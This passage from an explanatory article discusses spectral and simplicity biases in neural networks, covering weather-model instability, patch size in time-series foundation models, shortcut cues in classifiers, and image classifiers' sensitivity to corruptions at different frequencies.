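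The researchers then added strong random noise to the starting maps. Two of the stable models, Aurora and SFNO, removed the noise and produced realistic weather, while GraphCast's error grew exponentially. Aurora recovered realistic forecasts even when its starting map was a picture of a cat. Stability therefore seems to depend more on how a model responds to small errors in its own output than on how well it reproduces the spectrum in one step.

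*StretchCast* (2026) credits training on several steps at a time with preserving some fine detail in long rollouts, but Subich and colleagues report that it tends to increase smoothing. They suspect the model learns to make each forecast a good input for the next step as well as an accurate prediction.

### Time-series models that miss rapid variation

A time-series foundation model trains on many kinds of numerical series, such as electricity use and traffic, and then forecasts series it hasn't seen. Amazon's Chronos treats each value as a token, much as a language model treats a word. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, turns each patch of consecutive values, typically 16, into one token. Its developers validated the changes on standard benchmarks, but Zhang and Gilpin found that the original Chronos forecasts chaotic systems better than Chronos-Bolt does.

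Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, traced part of this difference to patch size. They compared Chronos-Bolt models with patch sizes of 1 and 16 on signals that combined a slow wave with a fast one. The model with patches of 16 failed badly on the fast wave, while the model with the smaller patches captured at least some of it.

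They attribute this to how the model embeds patches. They prove that, with random weights, patches from different frequency bands are embedded in nearly perpendicular directions, while patches of similar frequency share a small set of directions. The attention layers can then favour one set of directions and neglect another. In the trained model, the low-frequency patches dominated the attention scores. This separation can't occur when each patch holds a single value, because such a patch contains no wave.

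Frequency here refers to how the input series varies over time, not to the function the network computes. Yu and his co-authors suggest that attention favours slow patterns because these are strongest in most training series, though they note that a full explanation would require analysing training. If they are right, this is another case of a network learning the strongest patterns in its data first. Training the same model on series in which the fast waves are stronger would test this explanation, because the preference should then reverse.

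The loss is again a rival explanation, at least for chaotic systems. Chronos predicts a probability for each of many ranges of values, so it can represent two different outcomes at once. Models trained with a regression loss tend to forecast the mean or median of the possible outcomes. If a chaotic system is about to move into one of two regions, the mean may lie between them, where the system never goes. Yu and colleagues identify this as a separate bias, and it works much like the double penalty. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt differ in patch size, embedding and loss, so comparing the two can't separate their effects. Comparing patch sizes within Chronos-Bolt gives better evidence that patching itself suppresses fast waves.

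### Reliance on the simplest cue

A classifier that separates white swans from bears by colour can fail on a polar bear. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) to illustrate a network that relies on a simple cue when a better one is available. To measure the preference for simple cues, they built datasets in which every cue predicts the label perfectly. Each input in the main dataset has 50 coordinates. A single boundary separates the two classes along one coordinate, while along each of the other 49 the classes alternate in five slabs, which takes four boundaries. They define simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs, so the coordinate with one boundary is the simplest cue.

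To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simplest cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others didn't change its predictions. When the researchers removed the simplest cue from the training data, the networks learned the slabs and classified every example correctly, so the slabs weren't too difficult to learn.

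In this dataset, "simple" means roughly "low frequency". A function that alternates across five slabs completes about two oscillations along its coordinate, while the simplest cue needs only half of one. When networks could use either a five-slab or a seven-slab cue, they relied on the five-slab one. But spectral bias by itself predicts that networks learn complex cues late, not that they never learn them. A likely reason they never do, though this is an inference, is that the simplest cue already fits the labels, so the residual is close to zero and little gradient remains for learning anything else.

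Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that this explanation is incomplete. They made the simplest cue noisy, so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-slab cue still predicted all of them. The networks reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, and they still didn't use the slab cues. They had apparently memorized most of the training examples that the simplest cue got wrong, even though any one of the slab cues would have classified those examples correctly.

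This result also counts against the idea that networks use shortcuts only because shortcuts work. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe that idea as perhaps the simplest explanation of poor robustness. On this view, training gives a network no reason to ignore a cue that predicts the label. That explains the polar bear example well enough, but not why a network would prefer a cue that is 95% accurate to a perfect one.

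The link to frequency is weaker for images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten zeros and ones to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image revealed the class. The networks relied only on the digits, although one of the networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Telling zeros from ones is clearly the easier task, but the paper doesn't measure the frequency of either task. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer.

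Teney and colleagues' test with coloured digits is more direct, because the same factor changed which frequencies a network preferred and influenced which cue it used. A similar test on the slab data would stretch one of the slab coordinates tenfold. This lowers the coordinate's frequency but leaves the number of straight pieces unchanged, so networks should start using that coordinate if frequency determines their choice.

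Simplicity bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can widen the accuracy gap between groups in balanced data when one group is more complex for the network than another. The paper cites low-frequency bias as related work but doesn't establish that frequency causes the gap.

### Coarse and fine corruptions of images

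Image classifiers often fail on pictures with added noise, fog or reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues measured how this depends on the frequency of the corruption, meaning how fine its detail is. They added one wave at a time to test images and recorded the error rate. An ordinary classifier was very sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies.

Spectral bias doesn't predict this result. A simple reading of it suggests the opposite, because faint fine patterns would hardly change the output of a classifier that varied slowly with its input. Other experiments in the same paper suggest that fine detail matters because it is useful. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures reduced to their fine detail reached 50% accuracy, using features that people can barely see. Networks given only blobs of colour exceeded 30%. A corruption that destroys fine detail therefore removes information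 that the classifier uses.

Training on noisy images or adversarial examples made classifiers more robust to fine corruptions and less robust to coarse ones. Ford and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues describe such networks as biased towards low frequencies, meaning that they rely on coarse parts of the image. This bias results from the choice of training data.

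Even image frequency only partly predicts robustness. Fog mostly changes the coarse parts of an image, so the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to coarse waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in light fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest fog. Real fog and random noise can have the same amplitudes but different phases, which may be why robustness to one didn't transfer to the other.

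Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the image frequencies a classifier is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Adding a penalty during training changed which frequencies the classifier was sensitive to and improved accuracy on robustness tests. That much variation would be hard to reconcile with a fixed frequency preference built into all networks.

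### Do larger models outgrow these failures?

Size doesn't predict which weather models remain stable. The table uses Lehmann and colleagues' results for near-surface air temperature. Fine-scale energy is divided by its value in real weather, so 1 is correct. It is averaged over the last 30 days of the run, or the last 30 days before the blow-up if there was one.

| Model | Parameters | Days until blow-up | Fine-scale energy |
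|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 4.7 billion | 431 | 2,000 |
| Aurora | 1.3 billion | none in 730 | 0.8 |
| SFNO | 289 million | none in 730 | 0.8 |
| Pangu-Weather | 256 million | none in 730 | 0.7 |
| AIFS | 253 million | 41 | 0.6 |
| FourCastNet | 75 million | 8 | 900,000 |
| GenCast | 57 million | 76 | 1.0 |
| GraphCast | 37 million | 360 | 3.7 |
| DLESyM | 3.5 million | none in 730 | 0.03 |

These models differ in much more than size, so Lehmann and colleagues also trained small versions of Aurora. A version with 113 million parameters was stable and reproduced the seasons as accurately as the full model, but one with 21 million lost the realistic seasonal cycle.

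Keeping fine detail doesn't require a larger model either. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) replaced a climate model with one a tenth of its size. The smaller model kept 86% of the fine-scale power in rainfall patterns, compared with 36% for the larger one. They also changed the loss, made the model random and redesigned its layers, so the gain can't be credited to the loss alone. A larger model trained on squared error might learn to predict more of the fine scales, but it would still blur whatever is unpredictable in the atmosphere.

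In the shortcut experiments, networks with one or two layers and 100 to 300 units per layer all scored about 95% when the simplest cue was noisy. A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on the simplest cue when 249 complex ones were available. Removing the simplest cue from the data made the networks use the complex cues, but combining several networks or training them on adversarial examples didn't. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a large pretrained model would do.

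For time series, Yu and colleagues warn that models with large patches and regression losses may do well on standard benchmarks but fail on other kinds of data. Smaller patches preserve more of the rapid variation but make sequences longer. A series of 512 values becomes 32 tokens with patches of 16 and 512 tokens with patches of 1, so standard attention compares 256 times as many pairs with the smaller patches.

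More varied training data has made networks more robust to image corruptions without increasing their size. Yin and colleagues used AutoAugment, which applies many different transformations to the training images. It improved robustness to nearly all the corruptions they tested and gave the best overall result on their CIFAR-10 benchmark.
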